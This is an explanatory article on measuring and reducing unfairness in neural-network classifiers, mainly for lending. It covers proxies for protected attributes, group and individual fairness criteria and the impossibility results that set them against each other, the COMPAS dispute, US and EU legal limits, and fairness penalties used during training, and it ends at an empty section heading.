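# Reducing unfairness in neural networks, and the unfairness that remains afterwards

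## How a neural network can treat groups and individuals unfairly

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat people justly, and what to do when they do not. Much of it concerns classification, in which a program sorts people into classes, such as loan applicants to approve or reject, or defendants to release or hold. Many of these programs are neural networks, which are statistical models trained on past cases. Anti-discrimination law lists characteristics, including sex, race and age, on which such decisions should not unfairly depend. Researchers call these characteristics "protected attributes", and use "mitigation" to mean any deliberate change meant to reduce unfairness.

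*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) explains, for the case of lending, the two kinds of complaint that US law recognises. Disparate treatment means that the lender used the protected attribute, or a stand-in for it, to make decisions. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for one group. A neural network can lead to either complaint even if nobody intended it.

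### From features to a decision

A lender describes each applicant by a list of numbers called features, such as income, debts and years at the current address. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curved function, and repeats this over several layers. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm compares past borrowers' scores with whether they repaid, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the errors. If training works well, the score r(x) for an applicant with features x is close to the share of such applicants who repay.

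The lender then approves the applicant if the score r(x) is at least a threshold t, and refuses otherwise. The textbook chapter *Classification* shows that a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest mistakes when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that the best threshold changes when one kind is worse. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, a loan makes money on average only if the score is above 0.8.

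Engineers call a network trained in this way, purely for accurate prediction, the base model. Its training makes no reference to groups, yet groups can fare differently under it in at least two ways. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a network that performs worse for some groups, often because the training data include too few of their members, and a network whose predictions depend on the protected attribute, often because the attribute and the outcome are correlated in the training data. Anyone commissioning a correction can confuse these two problems, as researchers do. The review covered 415 papers and found that researchers regularly cite one problem as the motive for work that addresses the other.

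### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Removing the protected attribute from the records before training does not guarantee equal treatment, because other features carry the same information. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, and US credit law requires it of credit-scoring models. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose twenty years of training data contain nothing about skin colour. People from one postal code often defaulted, so the trained system predicts default for people who live there, and the bank's refusals will correlate with skin colour if postal code does.

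A feature that correlates with a protected attribute is a proxy for it. Some proxies work alone, such as the first name on a résumé. Others work only in combination, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example. Combinations are the harder problem because no single item in them looks suspicious. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, and the two averages are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing a person's group from that feature succeeds about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With 100 such features, each independent of the others, the best guess succeeds 84% of the time, and with 400 it succeeds 98% of the time. For this reason, *Classification* describes the protected attribute as generally redundant in large sets of features. A network trained without the attribute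 can end up computing essentially the same function as one trained with it.

A model can give two groups different average predictions even when it has no column for the protected attribute. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter of Stanford MSE 125's course notes, shows this with simulated borrowers. A model given the protected attribute, true repayment ability and a proxy resembling a ZIP code produced average predictions for the two groups that were 0.105 apart. A model given only the proxy produced a gap of 0.147. The second model also lost the ability measure, which may explain more of the increase than losing the attribute does.

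The same redundancy appears inside networks trained on real data. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting income, without giving them the protected attribute. They then trained separate small models to recover group membership from the numbers in the networks' inner layers. These models scored 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

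Finding the responsible features takes some care. Lenders often look for a high overall correlation between a feature and a group, and this misses features that give a group away only at certain values. Sharma's alternative is to cut a feature's range into regions, compute the share of group members in each, and flag the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of all records and B is the strength of evidence that the practitioner demands. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and about 37% for a group that makes up 3% of it, so the test holds rare groups to the same standard of evidence as common ones. In one simulated feature, membership was concentrated in a single pocket of values. The highest share there was 0.78 while the overall correlation stood at 0.02, so a lender screening by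 correlation would have waved it through. On Adult, the test picked out the value "Husband" of the feature "Relationship" as a proxy for being male, which is hardly a surprise but does show how a harmless-looking column can restore a deleted one.

Deleting every proxy has drawbacks too, because many proxies also carry legitimate information. The length of a person's credit history, for example, gives some information about both their age and their reliability. Parikh and colleagues go further and argue that being able to recover group membership from a network does not show that the network is unfair, since features that matter for the task may differ between groups. The list of inputs is therefore little evidence either way, and judging whether a network is fair requires looking at its decisions.

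### Measuring fairness between groups

Group fairness means that some statistic of the decisions is equal across groups. The common versions use only three facts about each person: the group G, the decision Ŷ (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and the true outcome Y (1 if the person would repay, 0 if not).

A lender might use a neural network to assess 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 would repay. The network approves 48 of them and 8 of the 40 who would not repay. In group B, 40 would repay. The network approves 24 of them and 6 of the 60 who would not repay.

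| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | |
| Approval rate | 56% | 30% | 26 points |
| True positive rate (approved among those who would repay) | 48/60 = 0.8 | 24/40 = 0.6 | 0.2 |
| False positive rate (approved among those who would not) | 8/40 = 0.2 | 6/60 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% | 2 points |

Overall accuracy is 79% and nearly the same for both groups, but the lender approves one group nearly twice as often as the other. An auditor who compared only accuracy would miss this difference in approval rates.

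Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The approval rates in the example, 30% and 56%, differ by 26 percentage points. Many practitioners instead report a ratio, dividing the lower approval rate by the higher one. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) calls this ratio the p%-rule, with 100% as perfect parity. In the example it is 30/56, or about 54%, well short of the usual benchmark of 80%, which comes from 1978 US guidelines on selecting employees. The difference and the ratio can give quite different impressions when approvals are rare. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point but have a ratio of 50%.

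Demographic parity takes no account of who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that it rules out even a flawless predictor whenever the groups differ in their outcomes. In the example, a network that never erred would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. They proposed equalised odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

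P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

This requires equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0). A weaker version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. The example meets neither criterion, because a creditworthy applicant has an 80% chance of approval in group A and a 60% chance in group B.

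Published figures for the equalised-odds gap are not always comparable, because authors combine the two differences in different ways. Krco and colleagues add them, which gives 0.3 here, whereas *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) averages them, which gives 0.15 for the same lender. The meaning of "positive" also varies. In this example a positive is an approval, but many credit models predict default and count it as the positive class, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

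Lenders generally cannot equalise all of these measures at once across groups with different repayment rates, so deciding which ones they should equalise is hard.

### Measuring fairness between individuals

Group measures are averages, so a network can satisfy them while making indefensible decisions about individuals. Suppose the lender reaches demographic parity by granting 26 more loans in group B, all to people who will not repay. Both approval rates are now 56%, but the 16 creditworthy people in group B whom the network had refused still have no loan, and 32 others have a debt they will default on. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe a malicious form of this, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group so that their failures will justify turning the group away later.

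Their alternative is individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. To make it exact they need a similarity measure d(x, x′), which says how far apart two people are for the purpose at hand, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant respect to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. They also let decisions involve chance, so that a decision rule M assigns each person a probability of each outcome. The rule is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

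D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Say that two applicants have the same income, debts and payment record and differ only slightly in how long they have held their jobs, and that the lender puts their distance at 0.05. If one has a 70% chance of approval and the other 40%, the difference of 0.30 breaks the bound. Had their distance been 0.5, the same difference would have been acceptable.

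An ordinary threshold can violate this definition. With a cut-off of 0.5, an applicant scoring 0.51 is always approved and an applicant scoring 0.49 is always refused, so D equals 1 however alike they are. Dwork and colleagues avoid this jump by randomising decisions. Another option is to apply the bound to the scores and allow some slack, so that two people's scores may differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give the bound in this form.

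The main difficulty is choosing the similarity measure. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a gap in employment makes two applicants different, and no dataset contains the answer. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it.

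One narrow test of individual fairness requires little judgment about which people count as similar. It compares a person with a hypothetical copy who differs only in the protected attribute. If the two receive different decisions, the pair is an unfairness witness. A network that does not take the protected attribute as an input passes automatically, because its inputs for the two are identical, but it can still treat people unfairly through proxies for that attribute. Passing is therefore no evidence that such a network is fair. A useful check has to vary the proxies as well or use a fuller similarity measure.

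### Where engineers can intervene

Engineers can act at four points: on the data, during training, on the trained network, or on the decisions that come out of it.

Pre-processing changes the data before the network is trained. Engineers reweight or resample the records so that groups are better balanced, or transform features so that they reveal less about group membership. Sharma transformed features in Californian census records, where low educational attainment was a proxy for one racial category. Dropping the education feature made the income classifier less accurate, and using adjusted versions of the feature instead avoided between 51% and 89% of that loss.

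In-processing changes the training procedure or its objective. The engineer might add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, or train a second network to predict the protected attribute and reward the first network when that prediction is wrong. This requires access to the training pipeline and usually a full new training run.

Engineers apply post-processing after training. They may edit the network itself, for instance by altering some of its weights, or adjust only its decisions, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. Adjusting decisions works even on a network bought from a vendor who discloses only the scores. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite a survey of 341 studies, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some studies in more than one category.

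### Two senses of residual unfairness

Residual unfairness is the unfairness still present once mitigation has improved the chosen measure. It has two sources that call for different responses.

Some of the remaining unfairness was there from the start, and mitigation did not correct it. Suppose the lender raises group B's true positive rate to 0.8, so that equal opportunity holds and 8 of the group's 40 creditworthy applicants remain without a loan. That rate is the same whether those 8 vary in age and gender or are all women over fifty. Krco and colleagues cite earlier work on this risk, in which a correction for gender bias may not help older people. Dwork and colleagues note more generally that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets.

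Mitigation itself creates the rest of the unfairness. Parikh and colleagues forced networks to represent both groups in the same way internally, which brings the groups' rates of favourable predictions closer together. On the Adult dataset, the gap between these rates (the parity gap) fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40. The equalised-odds gap grew more on the Dutch dataset, where the base model had been nearly fair by that standard. It rose from 0.05 to 0.31, while the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01. Both corrections would look successful if judged only by the parity gap.

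Mitigation can also create new unfairness within a group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the protected attribute during training but keep it out of the finished network. Such a network can raise a group's approval rate only through features that partly reveal membership. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a network that reaches parity between the sexes by giving weight to hair length, which has no bearing on the decision. This fails to help women with short hair and unintentionally helps men with long hair. Setting a separate threshold for each group avoids this problem but treats otherwise similar people differently. If the cut-off is 0.6 for group A and 0.5 for group B, an applicant who scores 0.55 is rejected in group A but accepted in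 group B. Mitigation may also close a gap simply by making the better-off group worse off, which critics call levelling down.

To tell whether mitigation caused an unfair difference or failed to remove it, an auditor needs both the base model's and the mitigated network's decisions about the same people. If both models treat two similar applicants differently, mitigation failed to remove the difference. If only the mitigated network does, mitigation caused it. A team that discards the base model after deploying the mitigated network can no longer make this comparison.

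## Choosing a fairness target and knowing what it rules out

Before mitigation starts, someone has to choose which measure of fairness the network should meet. The common measures make different assumptions about the data, and meeting one usually makes it impossible to meet another.

### What each criterion assumes about the labels

Labels are the outcomes recorded in the training data, such as whether each borrower repaid. Equalised odds and equal opportunity compare people with the same label, so they are only as trustworthy as the labels. Hardt and colleagues advise anyone using these criteria to choose a reliable outcome first, and warn that the way people measure an outcome may be biased.

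A label can be a misleading measure of what matters, as in a widely used US health care algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024, *How to be fair?*). Less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so at any given level of predicted risk, Black patients were sicker on average. Fewer Black patients received the support they needed (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). An equalised-odds test with cost as the label would not have detected this, because a perfect predictor of cost would pass it.

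Demographic parity uses no labels, so bad labels cannot distort the measurement. It suits cases where the team distrusts the recorded outcomes, or where law or policy calls for proportional shares. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. As in the earlier lending example, though, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving people who will default.

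Another pair of criteria concerns what a decision or score means once someone has it. Predictive parity requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

Calibration applies the same idea to every score, so that among applicants who score 0.7, for example, the same share repay in each group. It matters most when a person uses the score to make a decision. If applicants who scored 0.7 repaid at different rates in the two groups, a loan officer would have a reason to treat the groups differently. Both criteria assume the labels are correct, and neither treats a difference in overall repayment rates between the groups as a sign of unfairness.

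Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace the choice of fairness target to beliefs about measurement. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as a student's perseverance, from what the decision-maker can record, such as a questionnaire score. One belief, "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely reflect the real qualities, and it supports calibration. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities and that recorded differences come from bias, and it supports demographic parity. Neither belief can be tested from a dataset alone, because the dataset doesn't contain the real qualities.

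A correct belief about what a fair world would look like is still not enough to choose a correction. Favier and colleagues imagine a fair world visible only through distorted records. Label bias changes some people's outcomes according to their group. Selection bias puts too many or too few of a group's members into the data, which may have happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where a fraud model relied heavily on tips from citizens. Even if two groups are equally ill in the fair world, equalising their treatment rates is not enough to restore that world. The correction must also reach the right patients, and changing the wrong patients' labels moves the model further from the fair world.

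Even sound labels are not enough to judge whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial activity with a trait such as the language spoken at home, which reveals the applicant's group. This looks like profiling. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment but differs between groups. Groups, labels and scores have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so any test based on those three alone must give the same result in both. Someone has to find out what the features mean and how they came to differ between groups.

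### Why the criteria conflict when repayment rates differ

Suppose the lender from the earlier example improves its network until it meets equalised odds, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved among those who would not | 8 | 12 |
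| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 48/56 = 86% | 32/44 = 73% |

The network now makes errors at equal rates, but it fails both demographic parity and predictive parity. Better engineering cannot fully remove this conflict, because even a network that made no errors would fail demographic parity, although it would meet equalised odds and predictive parity.

Take demographic parity first. Write p for a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. The approval rate is

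p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the network is useless because it approves people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) similarly proves that when base rates differ, removing group information from the features, both overall and within each outcome class, removes all predictive signal.

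Demographic parity also forces errors when it is the only fairness target. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a proof that any classifier satisfying demographic parity must make a large error in at least one group when base rates differ greatly. Suppose two equally large groups apply for loans, with 60 creditworthy people in group A and 40 in group B. A lender that knew exactly who would repay, but approved 50 people in each group, would refuse 10 creditworthy people in group A and lend to 10 people in group B who would default.

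For predictive parity, Chouldechova links the quantities in one equation. With PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved applicants who repay, it reads

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B, so if PPV and TPR are equal across groups, FPR must differ. To raise group B's PPV to 86% while still approving 32 of its 40 creditworthy applicants, the lender could approve only about 5 of the 60 who would not repay. Group B's FPR would then be 9%, compared with 20% in group A. This would require a network that better distinguishes group B's creditworthy applicants from those who would not repay. Without one, the lender would have to refuse more creditworthy people in group B to reach that PPV.

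Chouldechova's equation explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that high-risk defendants reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both findings were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if PPV is equal, the ratio of FPR to TPR has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but the error rates remained clearly unequal at the higher cut-off they preferred.

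Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They require calibration in the strict sense that a share s of the people who score s have the outcome. They also require that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who would not. Call these averages y and x. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

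(1 − p)x + py = p.

For group A this gives x = 1.5(1 − y), and for group B it gives x = 0.67(1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for the groups to have equal base rates, which makes the two equations identical. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges and loan officers as much as to networks.

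Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by changing the data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) aims to make predictions for an imagined world in which protected attributes have no unfair influence. The group criteria do not conflict in that world, but engineers must first estimate what it would look like, which depends on the same contestable beliefs about measurement. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) instead offers a compromise between the criteria. Its method uses the data as recorded and, according to the paper, does not undo harm from systematic measurement errors.

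A team should therefore report several measures, including those it did not target. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a single metric can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. It also cites a hiring study in which resampling the data to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity by the usual measures. When the researchers measured again using data from audit studies, which typically compare employers' responses to matched applications, a disparity of about 10% remained.

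### Whether group parity forces unequal treatment of individuals

The results so far concern conflicts between group measures. Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a short argument that group parity also conflicts with individual fairness. They start with a trained network whose scores differ between groups. Engineers leave the network unchanged and adjust its scores to make them independent of group, while keeping the average squared change as small as possible.

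Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with A's scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and B's from 0 to 0.8. The smallest adjustment that makes the two distributions identical lowers every score in group A by 0.1 and raises every score in group B by 0.1. If one applicant from each group has an original score of 0.55, their adjusted scores are 0.45 and 0.65, so a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses the applicant from A and approves the one from B. If the two applicants have identical features, the distance between them is zero, and so is that distance multiplied by the constant L. Individual fairness therefore requires them to have equal scores, however large L is.

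The argument holds for this example but not for every way of reaching parity. A lender could give everyone the same score, which would be useless for lending but, as Dwork and colleagues point out, is always individually fair. The argument also works only if the groups' scores overlap, because otherwise no two people from different groups would share a score. In the formal version, Benítez-Peña and colleagues measure distance between original scores, but two people can both score 0.55 for quite different reasons, and a similarity measure based on their features might not count them as alike.

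The assumption that engineers adjust scores after training matters more. If they instead retrain the network without the protected attribute as an input, two applicants with identical features get identical scores, and the contradiction at distance zero disappears. The network must then reach parity by weighting features that correlate with group, such as hair length in the earlier example. Applicants who differ only in such a feature will get different scores, and whether that breaks individual fairness depends on whether the similarity measure counts the feature as relevant. Benítez-Peña and colleagues say that similar conflicts arise at every stage of training and under looser constraints. That is plausible, but their argument about adjusted scores does not prove it.

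The other assumption is that the similarity measure ignores group membership. If the lender has reason to think a 0.55 indicates better prospects in group B than in group A, the two applicants are not at distance zero.

### When individual fairness brings the groups close to parity

Dwork and colleagues worked out how far apart two groups' approval rates can be when a lender treats similar people similarly. Their answer uses the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest possible average distance within pairs when each member of group A is paired with a different member of group B. If the groups differ in size, the calculation splits people into fractions.

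Individual fairness limits the difference between two people's approval chances to the distance between them. The earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by matching members of one group with members of the other. Averaging the fairness limit over these matched pairs shows that the gap between the groups' approval rates cannot exceed the earthmover distance. If that distance is 0.03, every individually fair rule comes within 3 percentage points of demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues also prove that when no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair rule produces a gap as large as the earthmover distance.

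In the example with evenly spread scores, if the distance between two people is the difference between their scores, the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.2. A lender that approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score would be individually fair, and it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Individual fairness therefore guarantees near parity only where the groups already look alike under the chosen measure. Where they do not, pushing for parity tends to make the treatment of similar people less consistent. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a test on the Adult census records in which a tool for removing group disparities made individual fairness worse.

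For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring parity between the groups and applying individual fairness only within each group. Later methods for pursuing both kinds of fairness develop this approach. Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the similarity measure so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group.

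### Binns's reply: the dispute is about similarity

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, builds on that last option and argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. In one example, a bank finds that women have repaid less often than men. It concludes that clerks were more lenient with men over deadlines, and that women were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank thinks it unfair for these factors to count against women, it can either require demographic parity or keep individual fairness and adjust women's records before comparing them with men's. In both cases, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman.

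If the bank instead finds that the difference reflects choices borrowers are responsible for, it can compare unadjusted records or require calibration. Binns concludes that the real disagreement is over why the groups differ. Demographic parity conflicts with comparing unadjusted records because they rest on opposite answers to that question.

This diagnosis is persuasive, but the bank still has to estimate how much of the gap between the groups is due to injustice. In the example with evenly spread scores, parity and individual fairness are compatible only if a 0.45 in group B counts as equal to a 0.65 in group A, which attributes the whole gap to injustice. A bank that attributed half of it to injustice would make a smaller adjustment and miss parity, and no formula gives the right share. Binns acknowledges that agreeing on such assumptions is difficult both empirically and politically.

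The reply also doesn't justify treating people within the same group differently. A bank's beliefs about men and women give it no reason to approve one woman and refuse another with the same record. The reply doesn't remove conflicts between group measures either, such as the COMPAS dispute, which Binns cites. Binns links equal false positive rates with a belief in structural bias, but the link holds only in part, because those rates depend on labels that the same bias may have distorted.

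### Choosing a target in practice

A sensible way to choose a fairness target is to start with the error that does the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives several examples. When a screening test only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most, which points to equal false negative rates. When a court decides whom to detain, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, so equal false positive rates matter. A physician who reads a clinical score against one threshold needs calibration. Equal opportunity suits a lender worried mainly about refusing creditworthy people, provided the repayment records are sound.

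Lost profit may narrow the options. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to estimate profits under different targets, for a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds is expensive because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group it is least able to classify.

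The choice of target also depends on whether the team has records of the protected attribute, since it needs them for at least a test sample to measure a group gap directly. Individual fairness does not require these records. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) recommends it when they are missing, but warns that enforcing it without monitoring group outcomes could make disparities worse.

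Finally, the law may allow a team to test with a protected attribute but not to decide with it. In US lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from considering race, religion, national origin or sex in credit decisions, with narrow exceptions, so separate cut-offs for each group are very risky. It also limits when lenders may ask about these characteristics, with mortgages as the main exception. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Neither text expressly addresses training a network with an attribute and then withholding it at decision time, so a team planning to do this needs legal advice.

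In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though sex and age are not on that list. The AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring of individuals, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, provided they meet safeguards and delete the data afterwards. This permission does not cover treating applicants differently by group. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

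US and EU rules were both changing in 2025. A US executive order in April directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. That same month, the European Commission proposed extending the AI Act's permission to process sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias beyond high-risk systems, and postponing the duties on high-risk ones. A team should check what became of these proposals before it chooses a method. If it may not use the protected attribute at decision time, it cannot set a separate threshold for each group and will have to correct unfairness earlier, in the data or during training.

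## Training a network under a fairness objective

Most in-processing methods need the protected attribute for the people in the training data but not for the applicants whom the finished network scores.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

Ordinary training reduces a loss, which is a number that grows with the network's prediction errors. The simplest in-processing method adds a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × fairness penalty.

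The penalty weight λ sets how much accuracy the engineer will give up for a smaller gap between groups, and λ = 0 gives the base model. Engineers penalise differences in scores, most often the absolute gap between the groups' mean scores, because training cannot use the gap in approval rates directly. Training relies on the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each network weight, and such a change almost never moves anyone across the approval threshold, so approval rates stay the same.

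Networks train on small batches of records. Suppose a batch contains two applicants from group A, who score 0.8 and 0.6, and two from group B, who score 0.5 and 0.3. The group means are 0.7 and 0.4, so the penalty, which is the difference between them, is 0.3. Raising either score in A by 0.01 would raise the penalty by 0.005, and raising either score in B by 0.01 would lower it by 0.005, so the gradient is +1/2 for each score in A and −1/2 for each score in B. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes both A scores down and both B scores up with equal strength, regardless of whether each applicant would repay.

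The prediction loss does depend on who would repay, and it can oppose the penalty. Suppose the applicant who scores 0.8 would repay. The network's last step converts a raw number into a score between 0 and 1. With the standard loss (cross-entropy, averaged over the batch of four), the prediction term pushes this applicant's raw number up by (1 − 0.8)/4 = 0.05, and the penalty pushes it down by λ × 1/2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08λ. If λ is above about 0.63, the net push lowers the score of an applicant who would repay. Because all applicants share the same weights, training can adjust their scores separately only as far as the features distinguish them. A network without the protected attribute has to make these adjustments through proxies for it.

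To train for equal opportunity, the engineer averages scores only over people who repaid. Equalised odds adds a second gap, calculated over people who did not repay. A batch may then contain too few of the relevant people to average over reliably. In CelebA, a standard set of celebrity photographs, 15% of the people are blond, and 6% of the blond people are men. A random batch of 128 photographs therefore contains about one blond man on average, and nearly a third of such batches contain none.

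### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Equal means do not guarantee equal approval rates. If group A's scores are 0.9 and 0.2 and both of group B's are 0.55, the means are equal, but a threshold of 0.6 approves half of A and nobody in B. Other penalties therefore compare the full spread of scores. They use a kernel, a formula for how alike two scores s and s′ are. The usual choice is

κ(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / 2σ²),

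which is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A smaller width σ makes it fall faster.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar scores also tend to share a protected attribute. For N people it is

HSIC = (1/N²) tr(KHLH),

where K is the table of similarities between their scores, L is the same table for the protected attribute, H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr adds up the diagonal. It can handle several groups, or a continuous attribute such as age. For two groups, with L equal to 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, it simplifies to

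HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² × (W_A + W_B − 2C).

Here p is group A's share of the batch, W_A and W_B are the average similarities within groups A and B, and C is the average similarity between members of different groups. The last bracket is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which some methods use alone as the penalty. The factor in front shrinks the penalty when one group is small. If a group makes up 3% of the batch, the same difference in scores produces a penalty about 74 times smaller than with equal groups, so λ must be much larger to have the same effect.

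Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose a penalty that compares the same averages as a ratio:

CS = log W_A + log W_B − 2 log C.

It is zero when the two groups' scores have the same distribution. For the batch of four, with σ = 0.2, W_A and W_B are both 0.80 and C is 0.39. The penalties and their pushes on group A are as follows.

| Penalty | Value | Push on the 0.8 applicant | Push on the 0.6 applicant |
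|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean scores | 0.30 | 0.50 down | 0.50 down |
| HSIC | 0.10 | almost none | 0.48 down |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 1.42 | 1.90 down | 7.78 down |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because λ can rescale any penalty. Group B's pushes mirror group A's, with the applicant at 0.5 getting the larger push. At this kernel width, HSIC applies almost all of the correction to the two applicants nearest the boundary between the groups, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty spreads it somewhat more widely. With a very wide kernel, both end up pushing all members of a group equally, as the gap in means does. None of the three penalties depends on who would repay.

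The theoretical case for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is weak. Liu and colleagues prove that when both groups' scores follow bell curves, the penalty never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and they infer that it controls unfairness more tightly. The inequality alone is no reason to expect fairer decisions, because the penalty can approach zero while the Kullback-Leibler divergence is still substantial.

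Their experiments are better evidence. On the Adult census records, with sex as the protected attribute, penalising the gap in means cut the parity gap from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points but more than doubled the equal-opportunity gap. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced the parity gap to 2.4 points and the equal-opportunity gap by nearly three-quarters. HSIC, an older method, did best overall in an independent benchmark, *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023).

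### Tuning a penalty and noticing when it fails

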